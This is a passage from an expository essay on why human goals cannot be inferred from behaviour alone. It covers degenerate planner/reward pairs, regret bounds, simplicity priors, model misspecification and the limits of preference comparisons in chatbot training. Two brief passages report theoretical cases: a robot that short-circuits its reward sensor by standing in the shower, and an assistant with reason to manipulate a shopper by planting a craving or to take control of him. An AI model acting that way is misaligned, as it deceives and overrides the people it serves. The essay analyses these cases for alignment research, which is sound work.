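| Fully anti-rational | To avoid the moves she makes, with −1 for each of them and 0 for any other | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | Any moves except hers |
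| Sign-flipped beginner | To lose | Looks one move ahead, but pursues the opposite of her goal | Losing moves |

The sign-flipped pair works because its planner, written −p, first reverses the reward function and then plans as p would. If the reward function is already reversed, the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

All five explanations predict every move she will ever make, but they differ on how well she plays by her own standards. She has never made a mistake if she is fully rational, whereas she loses a unit of value with every move if she is fully anti-rational.

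Most people would immediately dismiss four of these explanations, but not because of her moves. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue. Suppose an observer considers only the ordinary planner and its sign-flipped version, and initially thinks she is equally likely to want to win or to lose. If he gives the ordinary planner a probability of 99%, he will be 99% sure that she wants to win after her first revealing move. Watching a thousand games will not make him any surer, because a player who wants to win and has the ordinary planner makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and has the sign-flipped planner. If he gives each planner 50%, he will never learn from the games whether she wants to win.

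Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. Similarly, a description of what a person does cannot establish what she wants without a normative assumption about how the two are related.

### How much an assistant could lose

A guest stays for ten nights, and each night an assistant decides whether to open his bedroom window. The guest wants it either open every night or closed every night, but the assistant never finds out which. Each night the window is the way he wants it is worth 1 to him. If the assistant opens the window on seven nights, he loses 3 or 7, depending on his preference. If it opens the window on five nights, he loses 5 either way. That is half the maximum loss of 10, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates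 the same limit with two states, only one of which has any reward. The agent doesn't know which one, and the best it can do is alternate between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the general result. If Reg(π, R) is the regret of following policy π when the true reward function is R, then for every policy π

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max Reg(π′, R)

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the maximum on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′. However cautiously the assistant acts, there is some goal for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

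*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves the result for machines whose reward signal may be false. In one of its examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. Without further information, the robot cannot tell whether the reward for showering is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round.

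In the proof, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so for every reward function R, 1 − R is also a reward function. Because any kind of false signal is possible, the robot could receive the same signals under both and would then act the same way. Over t steps, its true total rewards under R and 1 − R add up to t. Suppose its policy earns G under R, where the best policy would earn M and the worst would earn m. Its regret under R is then M − G. Under 1 − R, it earns t − G and the best policy earns t − m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Choosing the R with the largest gap between M and m shows that the robot's worst-case regret is at least half that gap.

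The proof assumes that every reward function is possible and that nothing the assistant observes favours a goal over its mirror image. Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because under these assumptions the signal is effectively unconnected to the true reward. A little knowledge can remove the limit. If the assistant knows that the guest either wants the window open or doesn't care, it can open the window every night and cause no regret.

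The bound also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict an assistant's average loss. But an assistant can limit its worst loss to half only by hedging between goals. If it fully pursues one goal compatible with the observed behaviour, it may lose everything, like an assistant that opens the window on all ten nights for a guest who wants it closed.

### When the assistant can influence the person

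A person's policy also includes what he does after someone has manipulated him. Suppose a shopper sees a manipulative advertisement and buys the product. He may still be rational, with a goal that makes him really want the product once he has seen the advertisement. Or his goal may not have changed, and the advertisement made him act against it. Both explanations fit everything he does.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant unsure which explanation of a shopper's behaviour is right may have a reason to manipulate him. Suppose the shopper gains 1 unit of value a day if the assistant leaves him alone. The assistant could instead give him a craving so easy to satisfy that he would gain 30 a day if satisfying it counted as what he really wants. Even if the assistant gives this only a 5% probability, and he would otherwise gain nothing towards his original goal, the craving is worth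 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 a day on average, which is more than the 1 he gains if left alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward outweighs its small probability.

An assistant that is certain of the original goal can also have a reason to take control. If the shopper pursues his goal badly, making him fully rational would get him more of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet include anything like self-determination, which might count against doing this.

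### Why more environments do not help

An observer who knows the planner can learn much more by watching a person in several environments. In 2016 Amin and Singh showed that observing optimal behaviour in a sufficiently wide range of environments determines the rewards except for their zero point and scale. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two environments can be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each.

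An angler goes fishing on 73% of mornings when half the fish are trout and the rest are perch, and on 10% of mornings when only a tenth are trout. If he is noisily rational with rationality parameter β = 1, the only values that fit both percentages are 5 for a trout and −3 for a perch.

If β is instead −1, he chooses worse options more often than better ones, and the same percentages imply that a trout is worth −5 and a perch 3. Since β and the rewards occur only as a product, reversing the signs of both leaves his behaviour unchanged in every river. The usual model excludes this explanation by requiring β to be zero or larger, which is sensible, but no observation of the angler could support that requirement.

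The same holds for any planner. We can treat several environments as one large environment in which the state also records which environment the person is in. Her behaviour in all of them is then a single policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it.

Ambiguity about beliefs is easier to reduce in this way. If Alice played another hand in which she could see Bob's cards, her choice would show whether she wanted him to win, as long as she was still acting rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we could find out what a human Alice wants by watching her in such circumstances, but add that we would already be making a huge number of normative assumptions about her.

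### How people manage it

People routinely work out what others want, and they often reach the same conclusion. For example, nobody who watches the beginner lose at chess wonders whether she was trying to lose. This seems to show that people can infer goals from behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people agree about someone's goals and mistakes, they must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour, including views about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Lewis's Principle of Charity is an attempt to write down some of these assumptions.

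Seemingly obvious facts about what a person wants can't replace such assumptions, because inferring those facts from behaviour already requires one. If a man picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, we can conclude that he doesn't want to be stabbed only by assuming that he tends to do what he wants rather than the opposite. Asking him doesn't avoid the problem, because his answer is another action that his planner produces. If he had a sign-flipped planner and wanted to be stabbed, he would say that he didn't.

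The reply is convincing, but it does not show that the shared assumptions are wrong or hard to state. We need to assume very little to exclude a sign-flipped planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer the rest. It is harder to decide which of an ordinary person's choices are mistakes, and people agree less about it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants in the 1974 study disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

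## What prior assumptions can and cannot supply

A man buys a lottery ticket every Friday. He may enjoy the suspense and know that he will almost certainly lose, or he may want the money and greatly overestimate his chance of winning. An assistant should keep buying tickets for him if he enjoys the suspense, but should tell him the odds if he wants the money.

An observer can compare two such explanations, G₁ and G₂, using Bayes' rule in its odds form:

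P(G₁ | data) / P(G₂ | data) = [P(data | G₁) / P(data | G₂)] × [P(G₁) / P(G₂)]

The last factor is the prior odds. The factor before it measures how much better G₁ predicts the data than G₂ does. If both explanations predict a ticket every Friday, this measure is 1, so an observer who starts with odds of three to one in favour of suspense will still have those odds after 500 Fridays.

The man might instead toss a coin each Friday to decide whether to buy a ticket. This explanation gives each purchase a probability of only one half, so ten tickets in a row cut its odds against either suspense or money to about a thousandth of their prior value. Priors usually matter less as data accumulate, because the candidate explanations make different predictions. But suspense and money both predict every purchase, so the tickets leave their relative odds where the prior set them. *A Lecture Note on Offline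 RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point without priors: no estimator can distinguish two reward functions that generate data with the same probabilities.

Often the observer cannot even calculate how well a goal predicts behaviour until he has a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of a policy π given a reward function R as

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

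where the sum runs over all planners p. Suppose that men who want money buy tickets only if they misjudge the odds. If one in ten of them does so, the goal gives the man's purchases a probability of 10%, and if half of them do, 50%. Without P(p), the left-hand side has no value at all.

### The shortest explanation

The observer wants a prior that assumes nothing about people, and the obvious candidate is one that favours simplicity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million zeros have a very low complexity because a short loop can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. A simplicity prior, which is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, gives an object of complexity K a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit of complexity halves the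 weight.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to pairs of a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits a person's behaviour also computes that behaviour, since a program that contains both parts needs only a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function. The policy is therefore at most a few bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A few more bits turn a program for the policy into one of the degenerate pairs, such as a planner that produces the man's usual behaviour whatever his goal is, combined with a reward of zero everywhere. Together these steps give

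K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(policy) + a few bits ≤ K(simplest pair) + a few more bits

So whatever the simplest explanation of his behaviour is, the degenerate ones are almost as simple.

A similar argument applies to the sign-flipped pair, in which both the planner and the reward function are reversed. Reversing them adds only a few bits to the description, and reversing them again restores the original, so neither pair can be much simpler than the other. For example, a program that looks for the lowest number is as long as one that looks for the highest. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour contains a table of numbers that her actions keep as low as possible, the observer still has to decide whether the numbers are penalties she avoids or rewards she fails to get.

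Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the planner that ignores the goal, because running it takes about as long as computing the behaviour. Requiring a simple reward function does not exclude it either, since that planner can be paired with a reward of zero everywhere, which is as simple as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the basic degenerate pairs, but a hybrid could use one of them in some situations and another in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

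### Choosing a programming language

How many bits these operations take depends on the programming language. An object's complexities in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but the translator can be arbitrarily long. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the correct planner and reward function, and every other pair needs a very long program.

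Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their theorem to languages in which the operations add at most c bits, and leave it to intuition how small c has to be. If c is 20, a correct pair could still be a million times as probable as its sign-flipped version, or a millionth as probable. An anonymous reviewer who read a draft for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) objected that the constant might be large and that the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with it, and asked for an upper bound. The objection is a fair criticism of the theorem's strength, although reversing a sign takes a single character in most actual languages.

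Scientists can usually ignore the choice of language because data soon outweigh it. If one theory is 20 bits longer than another but makes each observation twice as probable, 20 observations offset the extra length. When two explanations agree about every observation, no amount of data can offset a difference in length, so the choice between them always depends on the language. An observer who picks a language because it leads to sensible conclusions about people has made a normative assumption.

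### Does a real goal compress behaviour?

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's goals and mistakes, is more complex than these. They give three reasons for the conjecture, but the theorem does not establish it.

There are three reasons to expect a sensible pair of goals and planning method to be more complex than the degenerate pairs. First, human biases are detailed. In an experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how far each person falls short of her goals in every situation, while under the degenerate pairs this shortfall is the same everywhere. Second,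 judgements about what counts as a bias vary between people, and even with the order of the questions, so a sensible pair also contains information about whoever made the judgement. Third, people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour, without success.

The NIPS reviewer called the corresponding assumption in the draft strong and unjustified, but found the authors' reply convincing. The reasons make it plausible that the sensible pair is complex, but even a very long pair could be the shortest way to compute what people do, because human behaviour is complex too. The extra money people pay for chocolate, for example, is already part of their policy.

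One argument for favouring simple explanations is that if people have goals and pursue them imperfectly, a search for the shortest description of their behaviour ought to find those goals. For example, "wants to win, looks one move ahead" is far shorter than a list of a chess beginner's moves in every possible position.

The shortest program for a policy outputs only the policy. The observer needs both a planner and a reward function, and nothing in the program has to mark where one ends and the other begins. Suppose a woman wants to sleep well but eats biscuits late at night. The shortest program for her behaviour might add the value of sleep to a pull towards sugar that grows after ten o'clock, then pick the action with the highest total. If the pull is part of her reward function, she likes biscuits and an assistant should buy more of them. If it is part of her planner, it is a weakness,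 and the assistant should perhaps keep biscuits out of the house. Moving the pull from one part to the other leaves her behaviour unchanged and barely changes the program's length.

A degenerate pair can also use a real goal by including it in the planner, for example as the instruction "ignore the reward function and play like someone who wants to win and looks one move ahead". The pair is then only slightly longer than the sensible pair. A preference for shorter descriptions may still favour the sensible pair, but by a margin that depends on the language in which the pairs are described.

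Some researchers use Occam's razor to argue against positing a goal at all. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that people learn from their society how to behave, and that acting rationally is one of the norms they learn. On this view, theories of rational choice make more assumptions to explain the same behaviour, because they need both a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for every context. This comparison is informal because it counts assumptions rather than bits, but if it is right, the simplest account of a person contains no reward function for an assistant to serve.

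Physicists divide what they observe into laws and initial conditions, though one could equally put the whole history of the universe into a single "law". The argument against simplicity may therefore seem to count against physics too, but physicists can often test the division by starting an experiment from different conditions and checking that the same law still works. The equivalent test for a person would be to give her a different goal and see what stays the same about how she pursues it.

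### Learning from people whose goals are known

Most inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming a planner in advance, usually a noisily rational one. This excludes the sign-flipped and degenerate pairs, but also treats every regular pattern as a preference and only random deviations as mistakes. If the woman eats biscuits every night, the method will infer that she wants them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that eliciting preferences always requires a theory of value, and that designers should admit this dependence instead of treating preferences as neutral facts.

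Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks in which the goal is known. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) trains a neural network to predict a policy from a reward function, using examples of reward functions and the policies they led to. When a person's goal is unknown, the method searches for the reward function from which the network would predict her behaviour.

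*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner and trains a network to predict the reward of any state directly from recordings of what a person did. The recordings can include clumsy attempts, or gestures meant to communicate a goal rather than achieve it, and the designer does not have to explain why people behave as they do. The method came close to the best possible score on the benchmark from the 2019 paper. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

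A network trained to predict people's rewards from their behaviour gets its prior from the choice of people in its training data. When trained to minimise squared error, it predicts the average reward among all the people in those data who behaved in a given way. If 70% of the ticket buyers in the data wanted money and 30% wanted suspense, the network will assign every new ticket buyer the same 70–30 mixture of the two reward functions.

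Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited training data, no method can do better on average, provided that behaviour and goals are related in the same way in training and in use. This condition is hard to meet. A volunteer told to fetch a red block may mainly want to go home, so the recorded goal would be wrong. Even if she adopts the goal, she may plan a five-minute task quite differently from a career. Researchers can label goals reliably only where everyone agrees what the goal is, but an assistant most needs help in cases where people disagree about the goal.

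### Assuming that goals are simple

An observer can also restrict the reward function. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do this for goals that may change over time. They assume a noisily rational planner, so the reward functions that fit a given policy differ only by potential shaping. Because the goal may change, the observer has to choose a potential for each state at every time step, which means 2,400 numbers for 100 states and 24 time steps.

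Shehab and colleagues propose two ways to choose reward functions that can change over time. The first looks for the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and finds the longest final period that a single reward function could explain, then repeats this for each earlier period until it reaches the start. They prove that no other solution has fewer changes, and that the computing time stays manageable as problems grow. The second looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible, without specifying the features in advance. This problem is harder, and they solve an approximation of it.

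The assumption that goals change rarely fits a student who works on weekdays and relaxes at weekends better than a runner whose enjoyment fades a little with every kilometre. Preferring simple rewards helps only because the planner is already fixed. If the observer could choose the planner too, a reward of zero would fit any behaviour, and it would be the simplest choice because it never changes and needs no features.

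Economists similarly restrict the class of preferences they consider when they infer them from a finite list of purchases. In each case, the restriction does not make the true goal simple, and if that goal is outside the class, the method will return the wrong one.

### Inferring one value from another

People have many preferences they never get a chance to show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, despite never having met this person or seen how they react to scorpions. Statistics about other people can help predict some unobserved preferences, as when Spotify recommends a band that a listener has never heard. They are less useful for highly personal situations, and they cannot help with outcomes that have never happened to anyone, such as a new kind of catastrophe.

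de Font-Reaulx argues that we can predict such values because most of them serve other values. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy, and a scorpion is a threat to that. If r(o) is what an outcome o is worth to a person for its own sake, its total value is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects. The impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of x, according to the person's own beliefs.

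In one of his examples, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose she believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%, and catching flu would be 50 units of value worse for her than avoiding it. If she values vaccination only for reducing this risk, it is worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 units to her. Her choice can also be used to infer how bad flu is for her. If she loses 2 units of value by going to the clinic and goes anyway, catching flu must be at least 2/0.06, or about 33, units worse for her than avoiding it. A method that only assigned a reward to being vaccinated would predict her choice correctly but would not identify her goal of avoiding flu, so it could not predict that she would also avoid a coughing colleague.

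This is a promising way to extend what an observer already knows, because a few basic values and a person's beliefs can determine thousands of other values. But the observer needs to know those beliefs. If he does not know how effective Miriam thinks the vaccine is, her trip to the clinic is evidence only about the product of that belief and her dislike of flu. The formula also does not determine which values are positive and which are negative. Reversing every intrinsic value reverses every value derived from them, so a Miriam who wants flu and always acts against her own wishes fits her behaviour just as well. And if an outcome affects nothing that Miriam is known to care about, such as the extinction of a beetle she has never heard of, the formula leaves only r(o), which the observer cannot infer from her other values.

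Researchers also disagree about how much of human valuing has this structure. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscientific evidence that the brain computes expected values, while *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* treats rational calculation as a learned habit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees that preferences derive from values and reasons, but objects that expected utility theory does not explain where preferences should come from. Even complete knowledge of a person's values and beliefs would not settle every question about how to help them. De Font-Reaulx leaves open, for example, whether an assistant should help a man get cigarettes if he smokes only because he wrongly believes smoking is harmless.

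### The price of a wrong planner

Every stronger prior can be wrong. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person on a grid looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a modest reward at the bottom, without noticing a much larger one at the top. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that she considers the bottom reward nearly as good as the top one. In simulations, irrationality of other kinds harmed inference far more when the observer assumed noisy rationality than when the observer knew its type. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, inference can even be more accurate for a person with structured irrationality than for a perfectly rational one, if the observer models that irrationality well.

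Fitting the wrong model can also suggest biases that do not exist. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) simulated an unbiased learner that followed Bayes' rule, then fitted a popular model of human learning to its choices. The fitted model showed biases towards good news and towards confirming earlier beliefs, just as it does with human data. These biases appeared because the learner adjusts its opinions less as it gains experience, while the model assumes constant rates of adjustment. An assistant that relied on such a model might try to correct mistakes that a person never made.

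Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred goal. Their theorem covers actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any record and any assumed model, there is a true model of the person that differs from the assumed one by as little as we like in every state and makes every recorded action the most likely one. Under that true model, the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

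The proof adds narrow spikes of probability at exactly the recorded actions. If a driver turned the wheel by 12.3 degrees, for example, the true model might make angles extremely close to 12.3 far more likely under one particular goal. The spike is so narrow that the two models remain almost identical. Hong and colleagues regard this as too contrived to happen often, and they also prove a reassuring result:

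average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the two models

The divergence measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's, and c measures how sharply those probabilities respond to the reward. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla as the reward for chocolate rises. This condition rules out the spikes, but Hong and colleagues found that it can also fail in simple navigation problems.

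The bound may be too loose to guarantee useful accuracy. Suppose there are five actions, rewards are at most 1, the true discount factor is 0.89 and the assumed one is 0.9. A further result of theirs then limits the divergence to 9.1, but a model that assigns equal probability to all five actions has a divergence of at most 1.6 from anyone's behaviour.

Experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging. Some used simulated people crossing a grid that contained lava, who either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about the near future. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the assumed model from a nearly perfect pilot towards an imitation of these players, the estimate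 of where the players were trying to land improved steadily. However, the unknown goal in all these experiments was a single number, either the reward at the destination or the position of the landing pad.

Without such a restriction on the goal, inference can be much less accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in an inferred reward function by the distance between its ranking of policies and the true reward function's ranking, where 1 means opposite rankings. They prove that if a planner's behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, as it does under noisy rationality, arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to distances arbitrarily close to 1.

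Some of these errors are harmless. If β is 1, a person who likes tea better than coffee by 0.001 picks tea 50.025% of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.975% of the time. Confusing the two counts as the largest possible error, but makes either of them only 0.001 worse off per drink. The error would matter more if they cared a lot about their drinks but chose almost at random.

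A wrong assumption about a person's patience can lead to bad advice. Suppose a woman has a discount factor of 0.95 a year and can take a course that requires effort she values at 945 now and brings a benefit of 1,000 next year. The benefit is worth 950 to her now, so taking the course is better than doing nothing by 5, and with β at 1 she signs up 99.3% of the time. An observer who knows the benefit but assumes a discount factor of 0.96 values it at 960 now, so to explain her choices he must infer that she values the effort at 955. If he later corrects the discount factor but keeps the inferred reward function, the course will seem worse than doing nothing by 5, and his assistant will advise her against it.

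Skalse and Abate prove that any error about the discount factor or about what the person's actions lead to, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5. The smaller the error, the larger the rewards have to be. With an assumed discount factor of 0.951, a course of action that is better than doing nothing by 5 would seem worse than doing nothing only if its benefit were more than 5,000.

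A wrong β in the noisy-rationality model only rescales the inferred rewards, so with unlimited data the ranking of policies stays correct. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that any other kind of error in the model can make part of the ranking wrong. If the assistant only needs the best policy in the same environment, the person only has to take the best actions most often. Someone who orders dessert most evenings against her own better judgement does not meet even this weaker condition.

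Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate goals could rule out the reward functions that cause the largest errors, but this helps only if the true goal remains among the candidates. A tighter restriction protects better against a wrong model of the planner but is more likely to exclude the true goal. Many models of the planner assume that a person's policy never changes, which is wrong for anyone who is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) develops methods for inferring the goals of such people.

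More data do not necessarily expose a wrong assumption. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) recounts a 2020 result by Frick, Iijima and Ishii about people who learn from one another's choices. If these people are even slightly wrong about how common different types of people are, they can all become certain of something false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that in inverse reinforcement learning, a wrong model of the person still yields a definite reward function.

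Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 result that some predictions about a changed environment are the same under every assumption that fits the data. An observer can therefore sometimes tell which conclusions depend on his assumptions, even if he cannot tell whether those assumptions are true.

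## What ratings and comparisons from people reveal

A developer wants a chatbot to give useful answers but has no formula for usefulness. Instead, a rater reads two answers to a question, such as how to stop a tap from dripping, and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a *reward model*, which scores every answer. In the usual method, described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the developer adjusts the scores until the Bradley-Terry formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour.

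The rater stands in for the people who will use the chatbot, and each choice between two answers is a rough measurement of how much better one is than the other. Averaging many measurements reduces random errors, but not errors that most raters share.

### Differences that raters overlook

If raters pick each of two answers half the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the answers are equally good. But one of them may leave out the step of turning off the water, and the raters may not have noticed. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates these cases with a formula that allows for limited attention:

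log odds = default + attention × difference in reward

The log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a rater picks the first answer. The difference in reward is how much better than the other she would judge that answer to be if she considered everything relevant. The default covers habits such as picking the longer answer or the one on the left. Attention replaces β and can vary between pairs of answers. The formula is loosely based on the economic theory of *rational inattention*, in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of informing themselves.

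Suppose raters pick answer A over answer B 73% of the time, so the log odds are 1. At least three explanations fit:

- A is better by 1, and the raters have an attention of 1 and no default.
- A is better by 10, but the raters have an attention of only 0.1 and no default.
- A is worse by 1, but the raters have an attention of 1 and a default of 2 in favour of A, perhaps because it is longer.

More raters would only make the 73% figure more precise. Xing proves that the same problem arises for any number of answers. An observer can assume any rewards and levels of attention, then choose defaults that reproduce all the choice probabilities. If the observer rules out defaults, the majority in each pair prefers the better answer, but the observer still can't tell a small difference that raters noticed from a large one they mostly missed.

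Low attention increases the number of choices an observer needs to see, even when he knows how low it is. Suppose one answer is better than the other by 1, there are no defaults, and he wants at least a 90% chance of identifying the better one. Xing's lower bound implies that he needs at least 3 choices if attention is 1 and 257 if it is 0.1, because the information in a choice shrinks with the square of attention.

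### How the best answer can come second

Uneven attention can also put the answers in the wrong order. In an example adapted from Xing, three answers about the tap have rewards of 2 (A), 1 (B) and 0 (C). A is long and technical, so raters find it hard to compare with the others, while B and C are short and easy to compare with each other. The raters have no defaults.

| Pair | Difference in reward | Attention | Log odds | Raters who pick the better answer |
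|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair and fits the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the chatbot will learn to give answer B.

This happens because the fitted scores rank answers by their overall share of wins, a voting rule called the *Borda count*, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 64% because it beats C by a wide margin.

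No set of scores could reproduce these choices exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each log odds is a difference between two scores, so the log odds of A against B, B against C and C against A must add up to zero. Here they add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Xing calls the part of the log odds that no scores can reproduce *cyclic*. It can exist even when the majorities form a consistent order, as they do here.

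Xing looked for such a pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Xing excluded ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log odds. In simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the cyclic part averaged 2.5% by chance alone, and fewer than one simulation in a hundred reached 4.2%.

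The pattern is probably real but small. Replacing the votes' probabilities with the best-fitting scores loses 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after correcting for chance. The evidence for the pattern is weaker if ties count as half a win for each model, since chance would then produce a pattern this strong about 6% of the time. Limited attention may not be the cause, because, as Xing acknowledges, averaging over people with different tastes and over different kinds of questions can also create cycles.

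The scores can be wrong even when the cyclic part is small. If raters give every long answer the same bonus, the bonuses cancel around any cycle, so the Bradley-Terry formula fits perfectly. A chatbot trained on these scores then learns to write needlessly long answers.

An experiment reanalysed by Xing gives more direct evidence that people differ in how well they detect the same difference. In it, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A given difference in angle shifted the log odds of the choice six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive one. The experiment can't show how much of this variation was due to attention and how much to eyesight or effort, and judging angles is much simpler than judging advice.

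### Better, but by how much?

In the bar experiment, a choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. Raters who compare answers likewise rank them. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows how much worse a chatbot can perform if its developer knows only the ranking.

Suppose a chatbot can answer questions either directly or carefully, by checking each step, and cannot tell in advance which questions are hard. On eight questions out of ten, both styles give a correct answer, but the direct one is worth 10 to raters and the careful one 9, because the direct one is shorter. On the other two, the direct answer contains a mistake and is worth 0, while the careful one is still worth 9. The careful style is worth more on average (9 versus 8) but loses 80% of the comparisons.

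If the mistakes were trivial, the direct answers to the two hard questions might be worth 8 instead of 0. The direct style would then have the higher average, 9.6 compared with 9. The raters would make exactly the same choices, so no training method that uses only error-free comparisons can be right in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues generalise this by treating a language model as a collection of m ways of answering and a rule that chooses one for each question. Training changes only the rule, which cannot treat every possible question separately. They prove that for every such model and every training method that relies on error-free comparisons, the answers can have values for which the best possible rule's average value is at least on the order of √m times that of the rule the method finds. This holds even if raters compare every pair of answers to every question.

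Someone who makes mistakes can reveal more, because under the Bradley-Terry formula the rate of mistakes shows the strength of a preference. Zhao and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for noisy comparisons, in which the loss grows even faster, in proportion to m. But this theorem covers a different version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater picks an answer worth u over one worth v with probability

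u / (u + v)

Under this rule, she picks an answer worth 10 over one worth 5 two thirds of the time, and picks an answer worth 0.2 over one worth 0.1 just as often. Her choices therefore reveal how many times better one answer to a question is than another, but not whether the question matters much to her.

The usual formula uses exponentials of the values, so the rater's choices reveal differences between values instead of ratios. Adding the same amount to the value of every answer to a question changes neither her choices nor the best rule. The theorem therefore does not show that comparisons with the usual kind of noise are insufficient. Zhao and colleagues object to relying on such noise for the more practical reason that developers usually cannot verify its form. They also doubt that raters' mistakes reveal much about the value of careful reasoning.

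One experiment tested whether comparisons penalise careful reasoning, using pairs of correct answers to 50 maths and reasoning questions. In each pair, one answer included *backtracking*, where the model returns to an earlier step to check or correct it. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a language model standing in for a human rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. This preference is sensible when both answers are correct. The harm would come if a model trained on such preferences then faced questions where the direct approach fails, but the experiment did not measure this.

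### Raters who want different things

So far all raters have had the same goal. When they disagree, even comparisons that follow the usual formula can hide how strongly each of them feels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss by the *distortion* of a training method:

distortion = highest average value achievable / average value achieved

The distortion of a method is the largest ratio, for any population of users, of what a developer could achieve by knowing every user's values to what the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. Values lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the same β.

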